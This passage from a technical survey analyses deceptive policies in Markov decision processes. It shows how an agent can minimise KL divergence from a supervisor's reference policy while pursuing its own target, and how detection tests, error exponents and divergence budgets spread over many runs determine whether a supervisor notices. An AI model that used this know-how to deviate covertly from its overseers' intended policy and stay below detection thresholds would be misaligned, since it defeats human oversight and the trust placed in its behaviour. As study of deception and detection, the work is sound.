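The automata are deterministic, so each path in the original MDP corresponds to exactly one path in the product, with the same probability. The path divergence is therefore unchanged, and the agent can solve the program in the product, where it must reach any pair in which its automaton has recorded success. That record is permanent even if the robot keeps moving, so the agent can then follow the reference policy without adding to the divergence. The same method handles simple targets that are not absorbing. For example, a patrol drives on after passing its chosen intersection,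 so each state must also record whether the patrol has been there.

A stationary policy in the product usually needs memory in the original MDP. For example, the robot may turn right in a cell if it has the parcel and left in the same cell if it doesn't. The reference policy can also have this kind of memory, as long as it is stationary in the product.

Some tasks never end, such as visiting a charging station again and again. For entropy maximisation, Savas and colleagues handle all of linear temporal logic with a more powerful automaton, the Rabin automaton. The agent must then reach a region of the product where it can stay forever while visiting certain states infinitely often. The deception program would need changes, because the path divergence is finite only if the agent copies the reference policy in every state it visits infinitely often.

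### References that only forbid actions

A supervisor may instead list the permitted actions for each state and let the agent choose among them. Karabag and colleagues call any policy that uses only permitted actions permissible, and they assume that the supervisor has no preference among such policies. The agent then minimises the divergence of its own policy from the closest permissible one, so it needs only one permissible policy that could plausibly explain its behaviour.

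In the four-state example, suppose the supervisor permits α and β but forbids γ. The highest probability of reaching s3 under any permissible policy is then 0.1, which "always β" achieves. An agent that must reach s3 with probability 0.2 therefore does best to imitate "always β", and the divergence is again 0.044. If the supervisor also permitted γ, the divergence would be zero.

This version has two complications. The first is that the agent may be able to linger without increasing the KL divergence. If the robot at the sticking door is allowed both to push and to wait, a wait of any length has a permissible explanation, so the argument that long stays increase the divergence no longer works. Karabag and colleagues therefore assume an upper limit on the occupation measures and add it to the program.

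The other complication is that the program now has additional variables π(s, a), the probabilities of the permitted actions under the closest permissible policy, and its objective is not generally jointly convex in x and π, although Karabag and colleagues state that it is. Suppose the supervisor permits a left and a right turn in some state, and turns always succeed. In one solution, the agent visits the state once and turns left. In another, it visits three times on average and always turns right. If π matches the agent's behaviour in each case, both solutions have zero divergence. Their average has two visits, with a left turn on a quarter of them, but the averaged π gives a left turn a probability of one half. The divergence is then 2 × 0.131 = 0.26, whereas a convex function could not rise above zero between two points where it is zero.

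A change of variables fixes this. Let z(s, a) = N(s) π(s, a) be the expected number of times the permissible policy would choose a if it visited s as often as the agent does. These variables satisfy the linear condition Σ z(s, a) = N(s), summed over the permitted actions. The objective becomes a sum of terms u ln(u/v) in which v = Σ z(s, a) P(s, a, q) is linear in z, so it is jointly convex in x and z. The problem remains a convex program of about the same size, and Karabag and colleagues' conclusion that the agent can compute its best policy still holds.

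### Maximum entropy as a special case

An agent that wants to be unpredictable, such as a guard whose rounds no burglar should be able to anticipate, maximises the entropy of its paths. If the MDP has K possible paths and the reference policy makes them all equally likely, then

KL(A||S) = ln K − H(A),

where H(A) is the entropy of the agent's path distribution in nats. Minimising the divergence is then the same as maximising the entropy. In an example from Savas and colleagues, one choice in the first state leads to two possible paths and the other to a single path. Tossing a fair coin at each choice gives the paths probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, with an entropy of 1.5 bits. The best policy makes the first choice with probability 2/3, so that each path has probability 1/3 and the entropy is 1.58 bits.

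For other reference policies, the divergence is the average of −ln Pr_S(path) over the agent's paths, minus H(A). The agent lowers the divergence by taking paths that are probable under the reference policy and by varying them, so it does not take the most common path every time.

The entropy problem does not always have a solution. Savas and colleagues describe a state in which the agent can stay or leave for good, and both actions always succeed. If the agent leaves with probability 0.5 at each step, the entropy is 2 bits. At probability 0.01 it is 8.1 bits, and it grows without limit as the probability falls toward zero. But an agent that never leaves has zero entropy, so no stationary policy is best. This problem does not arise with a reference policy that leaves with probability 0.5. An agent that stays for 100 steps on average still has 8.1 bits of entropy, but the supervisor's code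 uses an average of 100 bits to describe its paths. The divergence is the difference, about 92 bits or 63.7 nats, as in the last row of the table for the sticking door.

### When the reference policy is not stationary

Most of these results depend on a stationary reference policy. Suppose that the robot always moves in the direction it chooses, and the supervisor tells it to go right on its first visit to a cell and down on its second. Obeying gives zero divergence, but no stationary policy can follow both instructions. Any stationary policy will sometimes choose a direction that the reference policy never takes on that visit, so its divergence is infinite. The limit on the expected number of visits to a state can also fail, because it relies on an obedient agent having the same probability of return after every visit. If this probability rose towards 1 quickly enough, even an obedient agent's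 expected number of visits could be infinite.

The remedy is to add to the state whatever else the reference policy depends on, as in the product with an automaton. This takes little extra computation if the policy only distinguishes a first visit from later ones. If it depends on the time, a run of 1,000 steps turns the 400 cells of the large grid into 400,000 states. If it depends on the whole path, ten moves in four directions produce up to about a million histories. For runs of a fixed length, the agent can also compute its policy backwards from the last step by dynamic programming, as *Simulator-Driven Deceptive Control via Path Integral Approach* does for continuous states.

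## What the divergence says about detection error

The remaining reason Karabag and colleagues give for minimising KL(A||S) comes from hypothesis testing. Unlike the arguments from coding and luck, it concerns how often the supervisor is wrong.

### Testing a batch of paths

Suppose the supervisor watches n independent runs and then decides whether the agent followed the reference policy. (A supervisor could also decide step by step, with n left open.) The likelihood-ratio test then compares the constant c with the total log-likelihood ratio:

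L = Σ ln( Pr_A(path) / Pr_S(path) ), summed over the n paths.

The optimality of this test, mentioned earlier, is the Neyman–Pearson lemma. To prove it, choose a weight w and try to make

w × Pr(false alarm) + Pr(missed detection)

as small as possible. Each possible batch of paths adds to this sum. If the supervisor raises the alarm on that batch, it adds w times the batch's probability under the reference policy. Otherwise it adds the batch's probability under the deceptive policy. The sum is smallest if the supervisor always takes the cheaper option, which means raising the alarm when the batch is at least w times as probable under A as under S. This is the likelihood-ratio test with c = ln w. Any test that misses less must therefore raise more false alarms. *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) use the same weighted sum.

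L averages n KL(A||S) if the agent deviates and −n KL(S||A) if it obeys. In the four-state example with a task threshold of 0.2, these averages are +4.4 and −3.7 after 100 runs.

Karabag and colleagues argue that the optimal deceptive policy is the most likely "in expectation" to escape detection, because it makes the divergence, which is the average log-likelihood ratio for a deviating agent, as small as the task allows. *A Decentralized Shotgun Approach for Team Deception* (2024) applies this argument to a team whose supervisor removes any agent that fails the test, and minimises the largest divergence among the agents. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) applies it to a supervisor who sees actions as well as states, and calls the divergence a proxy.

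The divergence is a proxy for detection error. A missed detection happens when L falls below c, and the probability of that depends on the whole distribution of L, not only on its average. It also depends on c, which the supervisor sets from the distribution of L when the agent obeys, and that distribution involves the other divergence.

### The Chernoff–Stein lemma

For large n, the Chernoff–Stein lemma relates the two divergences to the two errors:

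- If the false-alarm rate has a fixed limit, the lowest possible probability of a missed detection falls as exp(−n KL(S||A)).
- If the missed-detection rate has a fixed limit, the lowest possible probability of a false alarm falls as exp(−n KL(A||S)).

Both statements concern the exponent only: the logarithm of the error, divided by n, approaches minus the divergence.

The proof of the first statement uses typical batches, which are those where −L/n is within a small distance δ of KL(S||A). When the agent obeys, the law of large numbers implies that a batch is typical with probability approaching 1 as n grows. The probability of a typical batch under the deceptive policy equals its probability under the reference policy times a factor between exp(−n(KL(S||A) + δ)) and exp(−n(KL(S||A) − δ)).

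Suppose the supervisor raises the alarm on every atypical batch. An obedient agent almost always produces a typical batch, so false alarms become rare. The deceptive agent escapes detection only if its batch is also typical, which happens with probability at most exp(−n(KL(S||A) − δ)).

No other test can do much better. If the false-alarm rate is at most ε, the batches that pass the test have total probability at least 1 − ε under the reference policy. Nearly all of that probability belongs to typical batches, so the deceptive agent produces a batch that passes with probability at least roughly (1 − ε) exp(−n(KL(S||A) + δ)). Since δ can be arbitrarily small, the exponent must be KL(S||A). Swapping the two policies proves the second statement.

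The limit ε on the false-alarm rate affects only the factor in front of the exponential, so a supervisor who accepted false alarms in 90% of cases would get the same exponent as one who accepted 1%. *The Generalized Chernoff–Stein Lemma, Applications and Examples* (Abou Faycal, Fahs and Issa, 2025) extends the proof to dependent observations, provided that the divergence is finite and grows with n, and that the log-likelihood ratio stays close to its average.

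### Which divergence matters

A supervisor will usually fix the false-alarm rate. The standard reason, given in *Asymptotic Estimates in Information Theory with Non-Vanishing Error Probabilities* (2015), is that misses tend to be worse than false alarms, so one sets a tolerable rate of false alarms and then makes misses as rare as possible. The exponent of the miss probability is then KL(S||A), but the agent minimises KL(A||S).

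In the four-state example the two are close, at 0.037 and 0.044. Setting exp(−n KL) equal to 0.01 gives first-order estimates, which keep only the exponent, of the number of runs for a 1% error:

| Error with a fixed limit | Error that falls to 1% | Divergence | Runs (first-order estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Missed detection | KL(S||A) ≈ 0.037 | 126 |
| Missed detection | False alarm | KL(A||S) ≈ 0.044 | 104 |

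The gap can be much wider. If the task threshold in this example is 1, the agent must always choose γ. KL(A||S) is then 2.30, but KL(S||A) is infinite because an obedient agent often ends in s1 or s2 and this agent never does. The supervisor can use a test that raises the alarm only when all n runs end in s3. This test never misses the agent, and two runs are enough for a false-alarm rate of 1%. The divergence of 2.30 correctly gives the rate at which the false-alarm probability falls as n grows, but the supervisor can't tell from it that missed detections can be zero.

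The agent's measure, KL(A||S), works less well in the opposite case. Suppose the reference policy is "always α", and the agent chooses γ with probability 0.2 and α otherwise. KL(A||S) is infinite, but KL(S||A) is only ln(1/0.8) ≈ 0.22. A run that ends in s3 proves the deviation, but until one occurs, the agent's record is the same as an obedient agent's. After ten runs, the supervisor still has an 11% chance of having seen nothing wrong. If the agent chooses γ in only one run in a million, KL(S||A) is about 0.000001, and the supervisor needs about 4.6 million runs to bring missed detections down to 1%. Such a policy may be excellent for an agent whose supervisor fixes the false-alarm rate, but the agent's own criterion rules it out because KL(A||S) is still infinite.

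The 20-by-20 grid with the less restrictive reference policy shows the same gap at ordinary values. The deceptive robot raises the probability of reaching the red cell from 0.001 to 0.3 at a KL(A||S) of 1.462, and the path distribution that attains this value has a reverse divergence of 0.35. Over four runs, the deceptive robot has a 24% chance of never reaching the red cell, and its paths then look like those of an obedient robot. A supervisor who put 1.462 into the formula for missed detections would wrongly expect four runs to be enough. With 13 runs and an alarm if any run reaches the red cell, both error probabilities are about 1%.

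### When the direction makes no difference to the agent

The two divergences predict different error rates, but the same policy often minimises both. In the four-state example, the mixed policy keeps s1 and s2 in their usual proportion, so the only evidence is the number of runs that end in s3. Any other policy that reaches s3 with probability 0.2 gives the supervisor the same evidence from this count, plus any from the split between s1 and s2. Reaching s3 more often makes the count stronger evidence. The mixed policy is therefore the hardest to detect for every number of runs and every false-alarm rate, and it minimises both divergences.

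The same argument works whenever the agent can attain the lower bound from the data-processing inequality. On the reported figures, the agent can do this in the grid with the less restrictive reference policy, but not in the grid with the almost fixed route. In the latter grid, a policy other than the one that minimises KL(A||S) might make missed detections fall more slowly.

For slight deviations, the choice hardly matters in any case, since the two divergences are then nearly equal. So is a third quantity, up to a factor of four. If the supervisor wants both errors to fall together, the best exponent is the Chernoff information,

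C = max over λ between 0 and 1 of −ln Σ Pr_S(path)^(1−λ) Pr_A(path)^λ,

for which the *Okinawa Lectures* give a proof. Exchanging the two policies leaves C unchanged. In the four-state example it is 0.010, about a quarter of either divergence. The sum of the two error probabilities under the best test is at most exp(−nC) for every n, so 455 runs guarantee a sum of 1% or less.

The literature sometimes confuses the two directions of the divergence. *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (Patil, Morgenstein and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who disguises a signal as natural disturbance in a physical system. It states that, with false alarms limited, missed detections fall at a rate given by the divergence of the attack from normal operation, which the attacker keeps small. The lemma instead gives the divergence of normal operation from the attack. The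 two are equal if the attacker's signal follows a schedule set in advance, because each is then half the integral of the squared signal. They can differ if the signal reacts to the state of the system, because one averages over attacked runs and the other over normal runs.

### How far off the estimates are

An exponent describes how the error behaves as n grows, but a supervisor has a fixed number of runs. In the four-state example, the best test only counts the runs that end in s3, so its error probabilities can be computed exactly from the binomial distribution. The table uses the lowest alarm threshold that keeps the false alarm probability at or below 5%.

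| Runs | Alarm if at least this many end in s3 | False alarm | Missed detection | First-order estimate of missed detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1.3% | 88% | 69% |
| 50 | 10 | 2.5% | 44% | 16% |
| 100 | 16 | 4.0% | 13% | 2.6% |
| 200 | 28 | 4.4% | 1.1% | 0.07% |

The supervisor needs about 200 runs to reduce missed detections to 1%, compared with the estimate of 126. If the limit is instead 5% on missed detections, reducing false alarms to 1% also takes about 200 runs, compared with the estimate of 104. At these sample sizes, the error in the estimates is larger than the difference between the two directions of the divergence.

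Most of the error comes from a term of order √n that the lemma ignores. Strassen's refinement includes it:

ln Pr(missed detection) ≈ −n KL(S||A) + zσ√n − ½ ln n.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the log-likelihood ratio of a single path when the agent obeys, and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability equal to the false-alarm rate. With 100 runs and a false-alarm rate of 4%, z is 1.75 and σ is 0.24. The three terms are −3.7, +4.3 and −2.3, so the estimate is 18%, much closer to the true 13%. The correction is as large as the main term, so two deceptive policies with the same divergence can differ noticeably in how often they escape detection if their σ differs.

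Strassen's formula also fails when the supervisor tolerates hardly any false alarms. Lungu and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite-sample expansions for the optimal error probability in asymmetric binary hypothesis testing*, consider 50 tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability either 0.6 or 0.25. They limit the probability of rejecting 0.6 when it is correct, and compute the lowest possible probability of accepting 0.6 when the correct value is 0.25. The first-order estimate is 0.0001% whatever the limit. With a limit of 1.6%, the true value is 0.1%. With a limit of 0.006%, the true value is 9.8%, but Strassen's formula gives 84, though a probability cannot exceed 1. A formula designed for limits that shrink exponentially with the number of tosses gives 8.3%.

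### Bounds that hold for any number of runs

Some inequalities need no limit at all. For n runs, let D be n times the path divergence, in either direction. Patil and colleagues use two lower bounds on the sum of the two error probabilities:

Pr(false alarm) + Pr(missed detection) ≥ 1 − √(D/2)   (Pinsker)

Pr(false alarm) + Pr(missed detection) ≥ ½ exp(−D)   (Bretagnolle–Huber)

These bounds on detection error hold for every possible test, because the lowest possible sum of the false-alarm and missed-detection probabilities equals 1 minus the total variation distance. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any one event. It is the same in both directions, so the agent can use whichever direction of the Kullback–Leibler divergence is smaller in the bound.

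*On f-Divergences* (2018) gives a slightly stronger form of the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, with 1 − √(1 − exp(−D)) on the right-hand side. This bound is better than Pinsker's only when D exceeds about 1.594. The table compares both bounds with the exact values in the four-state example, using KL(S||A).

| Runs | Lowest possible sum of errors | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber (stronger form) |
|---|---|---|---|
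| 1 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.15 | no information | 0.01 |

These bounds are the best justification for the agent's criterion. If KL(A||S) is small enough, no test is reliable, whichever error the supervisor cares about. At a divergence of 0.044 per run, Pinsker's inequality guarantees that the two error probabilities add up to at least one half for the first eleven runs.

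A large KL(A||S) does not mean that the supervisor will notice, as the agent with the one-in-a-million forbidden move shows. In the grid with the less restrictive reference policy, a divergence of 1.462 gives a lower bound of 0.145 on the sum of the two errors for a single run. But the agent reaches the red cell in only 30% of its runs, and the sum is actually at least 0.70. Minimising the divergence improves the guaranteed bound, which can be far from the agent's actual chance of escaping detection.

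Patil and colleagues also warn that the higher-order terms make the divergence a questionable measure of stealth over a finite time. They use it because the exact error probabilities of the best test are generally hard to compute. They leave better measures to future work, particularly for systems that must detect an anomaly as fast as possible.

A stricter approach defines stealth by the detection errors themselves. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic, 2022) studies attacks on machines that steer by camera images. It counts an attack as stealthy only if it can escape every possible detector at all times after it begins, and uses the divergence to prove that particular attacks qualify. An agent that repeats one deceptive policy run after run cannot meet this standard, because its total divergence grows in proportion to n, so it would have to deviate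 less and less as the runs continue.

### A supervisor who does not know the deceptive policy

A supervisor can run the likelihood-ratio test only if it knows the deceptive policy, and a real supervisor rarely will. One could object that the results therefore assume a supervisor that does not exist, and that a real one would miss far more deception.

The objection is weak if the supervisor knows the agent's target. In the four-state example, the best test counts the runs that end in s3, which the supervisor can do without knowing the probabilities 1/9 and 8/9. The *Okinawa Lectures* cover the more general case where the supervisor knows only that the agent's distribution A belongs to some set. With finitely many outcomes, the worst-case exponent for missed detections is the smallest KL(S||A) over that set. For the set of all policies that reach s3 with probability at least 0.2, this exponent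 is again 0.037.

A supervisor who does not know the target can use a universal test, which requires only the reference distribution. In the standard version, devised by Hoeffding, the supervisor records the share of runs that produced each outcome, computes the KL divergence of these shares from the reference distribution, and raises the alarm if the divergence exceeds a threshold. *Mismatched Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2021) describes this as a likelihood-ratio test in which the distribution that best fits the data replaces the unknown one.

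Suppose 100 runs in the four-state example end in s1 9 times, in s2 71 times and in s3 20 times. The divergence of these shares from the reference probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 is 0.044. For an obedient agent, the divergence exceeds 0.030 in about 5% of batches of 100 runs. A supervisor who uses 0.030 as the threshold would therefore raise the alarm, without having to specify in advance how the agent might deviate.

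Hoeffding's test has the same error exponents as the best test that knows the alternative. *Random Access Channel Coding in the Finite Blocklength Regime* (2018) therefore calls it "asymptotically universally most powerful". The proof uses Sanov's theorem and assumes a finite set of outcomes. Zeitouni and Gutman extended the test to continuous distributions by slightly enlarging the region that triggers an alarm, and *Robust Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Universal Hypothesis Testing for Continuous Distributions* (2017) continues that work. To first order, the agent gains nothing by keeping its policy secret, because the exponent is still KL(S||A) for a supervisor who fixes the false-alarm rate.

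Keeping its policy secret does help a deceptive agent when the number of runs is limited. *Second-Order Asymptotics of Hoeffding-Like Hypothesis Tests* (2022) finds that, in the term of order √n, tests with some knowledge of the alternative may outperform Hoeffding's. *Feature Extraction for Universal Hypothesis Testing via Rank-constrained Optimization* (2010) notes a more practical weakness of Hoeffding's test, which is ineffective when there are many possible outcomes compared with the number of observations. Even an obedient agent's observed outcome frequencies then differ widely from the reference distribution, and the threshold has to be high enough to allow for this.

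The 2018 paper on channel coding gives one safe threshold, which is the number of outcomes times (ln n)/n, where n is the number of runs. This threshold is very cautious. With three outcomes, it takes about 410 runs to fall below 0.044. With a million outcomes, roughly the number of histories that ten moves in four directions can produce, it takes about 450 million.

In the 20-by-20 grid, hardly any path occurs twice, so a universal test on whole paths is useless. The supervisor has to summarize each path by something simpler, such as the final cell or the moves made from each cell. A poorly chosen summary may discard most of the divergence. The agent's main protection is that the supervisor may not know which feature to examine.

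### The simulations of Karabag and colleagues

In their simulations on the random MDP and the San Francisco street map, Karabag and colleagues computed the log-likelihood ratio of each batch of 100 paths for the KL, L1 and L2 policies, but did not measure error rates. The KL policy had the lowest ratios in both environments, so they conclude that it is the least likely of the three to be detected by a likelihood-ratio test.

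The L1 and L2 policies had higher ratios even though their paths were more probable under the reference policy. The ratio also depends on how probable the paths are under the policy that produced them, so the L1 and L2 paths must be much more probable under their own policies. These policies are therefore more predictable, and their lack of variety is evidence against the agent.

Two weaknesses of the L1 and L2 measures help to explain the result. First, they compare how often the agent takes each action in each state, but this supervisor cannot see actions, so the measures penalise differences that the supervisor cannot observe. Second, they give equal absolute differences equal weight. Raising the expected number of visits to a state from 1 to 1.05 counts as much as raising it from 0.0001 to 0.0501, but the second change makes visits about 500 times as frequent, and a supervisor would find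 it much more suspicious.

The comparison is weak evidence for the KL divergence, however. The policy that minimises the average log-likelihood ratio was bound to have the lowest average, so the simulations mainly confirm that the calculation is correct and show how large the gap is. Comparing missed detections at a fixed false-alarm rate would have been a more independent test, as would a comparison with a policy that minimises KL(S||A).

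At the sample size in the simulations, the ranking of the three policies would not affect the outcome, because a supervisor could detect any of them by counting visits to the agent's target. A supervisor who raised the alarm whenever at least 60 of the 100 paths reached the target would make either error less than once in a hundred million batches, whichever policy the agent used. With a single path, the same crude check on the street map gives a false-alarm rate of 28% and a missed-detection rate of 10%. The choice between the three policies could decide whether the agent escapes detection only when there are a handful of paths, and Karabag and colleagues report no results for batches that small.

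## How much task success a given divergence buys

So far the agent has started from a fixed task threshold ν and looked for the smallest divergence that achieves it. If the agent can choose ν, it also needs to know how fast this divergence rises with ν. For example, a patrol might settle for reaching its intersection with probability 0.6 if that took only a quarter of the divergence that 0.9 requires.

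### The trade-off curve

Let p be the probability that an obedient agent reaches the deceptive agent's target, and let D(ν) be the smallest path divergence at which the deceptive agent can reach it with probability at least ν. The graph of D(ν) is the trade-off curve for a task performed once per path. D(ν) is zero up to ν = p, because an agent that obeys already reaches the target with probability p. Above p it rises, and it is infinite at thresholds that the agent can meet only with transitions that never occur under the reference policy.

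The minimum divergence is a convex function of the required success probability. The average of the occupation measures of the optimal policies for two thresholds satisfies the same linear flow conditions, so some policy produces it. That policy's success probability is the average of the two success probabilities, and its divergence is at most the average of the two divergences, because the objective of the agent's convex program is convex. An agent that raises its success probability only halfway from p to ν therefore needs at most half of the divergence required to reach ν, and usually much less.

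### The coin-flip bound

The lower bound from the data-processing inequality applies to every point on the trade-off curve. It is the divergence between the tosses of two biased coins, which land heads with probabilities ν and p:

D(ν) ≥ ν ln(ν/p) + (1 − ν) ln( (1 − ν)/(1 − p) ).

This bound requires no knowledge of the MDP beyond p. The table gives its value for the San Francisco street map (p = 0.28) and for the two reference policies in the 20-by-20 grid (p = 0.001 and p = 0.0001).

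| Task threshold ν | p = 0.28 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.001 | 1.46 | 2.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 2.76 | 3.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 5.89 | 7.96 |
| 1 | 1.27 | 6.91 | 9.21 |

The slope of the bound is the logarithm of the ratio of the deceptive agent's odds of success, ν/(1 − ν), to the obedient agent's, p/(1 − p). The slope is zero at ν = p, so a small gain in success above p requires almost no divergence. It grows without limit as ν approaches 1, but the bound itself is finite for certain success, where it equals −ln p.

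The bound depends on the logarithm of p, the probability that an obedient agent reaches the target, so making the target rarer raises the required divergence only slowly. Vurankaya, Milzman and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Exploration in Multi-armed Bandits*, prove that for very small p, an agent with a divergence limit of ε can raise the probability of an event to about ε/ln(ε/p). For ε = 0.1, solving the bound exactly gives a maximum success probability of 0.0225 when p = 0.0001 and 0.0047 when p = 10⁻¹². Making the target a hundred million times rarer therefore reduces the agent's maximum success probability by less than a factor of five.

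### When the agent can attain the bound

As Vurankaya and colleagues show in their proof, the part of the path divergence that the bound leaves out is

ν KL(successful paths) + (1 − ν) KL(failed paths),

where each divergence compares the deceptive agent's paths of that kind with the obedient agent's. This part is zero if the agent multiplies the probability of every successful path by ν/p and that of every failed path by (1 − ν)/(1 − p).

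This reweighting looks as if it would require the agent to know in advance how a path will end, but a stationary rule is enough. Let h(s) be the probability that an obedient agent in state s will go on to reach the target, and let

g(s) = h(s) ν/p + (1 − h(s)) (1 − ν)/(1 − p).

This is the average reweighting factor of the paths that continue from s. It equals 1 in the initial state, where h is p. The agent obtains the reweighted path distribution if it moves from s to q with probability

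P_S(s, q) g(q)/g(s).

Along a path, the factors g(q)/g(s) cancel except for the last numerator, which is ν/p for a success and (1 − ν)/(1 − p) for a failure. For ν = 1, the rule reduces to the Doob h-transform, a standard way to condition a Markov chain on reaching a target. *Rare Event Analysis via Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) gives this transform for discrete chains.

The agent still needs actions that produce these transition probabilities. In the four-state example it has such actions, because γ always leads to s3. In general, the agent only partly controls its transitions. *Action-Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Kullback-Leibler Cost* (2018) treats the randomness outside the controller's control as an additional constraint. Without it, the controller could choose its transition probabilities freely.

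In the grid, a robot in an open cell that chooses a direction with probability π moves that way with probability 0.1 + 0.6π, so every direction has a probability of at least 0.1. Suppose the reference policy always prescribes "right" in this cell. The other three directions are then already at the minimum, so the robot cannot carry out the reweighting if it would lower any of their probabilities. It can match the ideal only if moving up, down or left would each leave g at least as high as it is now. In most cells, at least one of these moves leads away from the target and lowers g.

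Randomness in the reference policy relaxes the condition. If the policy prescribes "up" with probability 0.2, an obedient robot moves up with probability 0.22. The deceptive robot can reduce this to 0.1, so g may fall by up to 55% on an upward move.

The gap between the bound and the true divergence has no upper limit. Karabag and colleagues show this with an MDP in which the agent's target consists of two states. To be certain of success, the agent must use an action that leads to the first with probability 0.4 and to the second with probability 0.6. The reference policy leads to them with probabilities 0.32 and 0.08. The bound depends only on the reference policy's total probability of reaching the target, 0.4, so it is ln(1/0.4) ≈ 0.92, but the path divergence is 1.30. If the reference policy reached the second state with probability 0.0001 instead of 0.08, the divergence would be 5.3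 and the bound only 1.14.

### The 20-by-20 grid

In the grid example, the robot starts in the top-left cell, and the supervisor wants it to reach each green cell with probability at least 0.4. The first reference policy minimises the expected time among policies that end in a green cell with probability at least 0.9999, so it follows an almost fixed route and reaches the red cell with probability 0.0001.

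The function g explains most of the agent's behaviour described earlier. With the task threshold of 0.3, g is 1 at the start and 3,000 in the red cell. In the first steps, moving left makes the red cell easier to reach and raises g, so the agent steers left. Near the green cells, an obedient robot has almost no chance of reaching the red cell. There g is about 0.7 in every neighbouring cell, so the reweighting changes nothing and the agent follows the reference policy.

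Karabag and colleagues report the optimal divergences for the grid but not the coin-flip bounds, which follow from their values of p and ν. With the less restrictive reference policy, the optimal divergence of 1.462 equals the bound. With the almost fixed route, the optimal divergence is 2.662, which exceeds the bound by 0.510. This gap is the extra evidence, in nats per run, that a supervisor gets by recording the whole path instead of only whether the robot reached the red cell. If the successful paths account for the entire gap, each contributes an extra 0.510/0.3 = 1.7 nats. A robot that could reweight its paths freely would reach the red cell with probability 0.36 at the same divergence.

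Rounding in the reported value of p cannot explain this gap, because p would have to be about 0.000018 instead of 0.0001. The exact match for the less restrictive reference policy is less certain, because if p were 0.00105, which rounds to 0.001, the bound would be 1.448. Any gap would still be small, so this policy must allow almost all of the ideal reweighting.

Changing the reference policy reduces the divergence by 1.20. The tenfold increase in p accounts for 0.69 of this, and the freedom to imitate an obedient robot's successes and failures accounts for the other 0.51.

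### From task probability to expected reward

Many objectives have degrees of success. An agent may want to collect as many parcels as possible, or to save fuel. Let r be the reward of a path, and suppose the agent maximises

E_A[r] − λ KL(A||S),

where E_A is the average under the deceptive policy. The Lagrange multiplier λ is an exchange rate: the amount of expected reward the agent will give up to reduce the divergence by one nat. For a reward that adds up over visits to states, this is still a convex program in the occupation measures. Solving it for different values of λ traces the trade-off curve, and the slope of reward against divergence at each point is λ.

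Without restrictions from the dynamics, the solution has a simple form. Let β = 1/λ and multiply the probability of each path under the reference policy by exp(βr)/Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Call the result S_β. For every path distribution A,

KL(A||S) − β E_A[r] = KL(A||S_β) − ln Z.

The right-hand side is smallest when A = S_β, so no other distribution gives a better combination of reward and divergence.

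If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, S_β is the coin-flip reweighting and β is the logarithm of the odds ratio. In the four-state example, raising the probability of s3 from 0.1 to 0.2 raises its odds from 1/9 to 1/4, so β = ln 2.25 ≈ 0.81 and λ ≈ 1.23. An agent with this exchange rate would choose a threshold of 0.2 on its own.

### Small deviations

Let v be the variance of the reward under the reference policy. When β is small, multiplying path probabilities by exp(βr)/Z raises the expected reward by about vβ, at a divergence of about ½vβ². Eliminating β gives

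gain in expected reward ≈ √(2 × v × divergence).

Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, proves this formula and derives the next term. Lam studies how wrong a forecast can be if the true model lies within a given KL divergence of the assumed one. This is the same as the agent's problem when the dynamics impose no restrictions. Such restrictions can't increase the agent's gain. *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) finds the same dependence on the standard deviation for a wider family of divergences.

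The square root arises because the gain is proportional to the size of the deviation, while the divergence is proportional to its square. Halving the gain therefore cuts the divergence to a quarter. If the reward is nearly the same on all paths an obedient agent might take, v is close to zero and a deceptive agent gains very little by reweighting those paths.

In the four-state example, v is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. At a divergence of 0.044, the true gain is 0.1. The formula gives 0.089, and adding Lam's next term gives 0.101.

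The approximation fails for rare targets unless the divergence is tiny. With p = 0.001 and a divergence of 1.462, it gives a gain of 0.054, but the robot in the grid gains 0.299. Adding Lam's correction raises the estimate to 0.54, which is too high. For small p, the correction is as large as the main term at a divergence of about 18p, or 0.018 in this case. For larger deviations, the coin-flip bound is safer to use. For rewards between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality also guarantees that the gain is at most √(divergence/2).

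### A fixed total divergence over many runs

Suppose the agent makes n runs and keeps their total divergence below a constant B. With B = 0.02, Pinsker's inequality guarantees that the probabilities of a false alarm and a missed detection add up to at least 0.9.

Since the gain grows only as the square root of the divergence, the agent does best to spread B evenly. Each run then has a divergence of B/n and gains about √(2vB/n), so the total gain is

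n × √(2vB/n) = √(2vBn).

A bound of the same form holds for deviations of any size. If the reward of each run lies between 0 and 1, a run with divergence Bᵢ gains at most √(Bᵢ/2). The sum of these bounds is largest when all the Bᵢ are equal, which gives a limit of √(nB/2) on the total gain. This limit also holds for an agent that changes its policy in response to earlier runs.

The table shows how many additional runs could end in s3 in the four-state example with B = 0.02.

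| Runs | Runs ending in s3 if the agent obeys | Standard deviation of that number | Additional runs ending in s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 30 | 6 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 300 | 60 |

The agent's total gain is √(2B) standard deviations of the total, or one fifth of a standard deviation when B = 0.02, however many runs there are. The gain is hard to distinguish from the total's ordinary fluctuation, which also grows as the square root of n. Over a million runs the agent gains a hundred times as much in total as over a hundred runs, but a hundred times less per run.

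### The square-root law of covert communication

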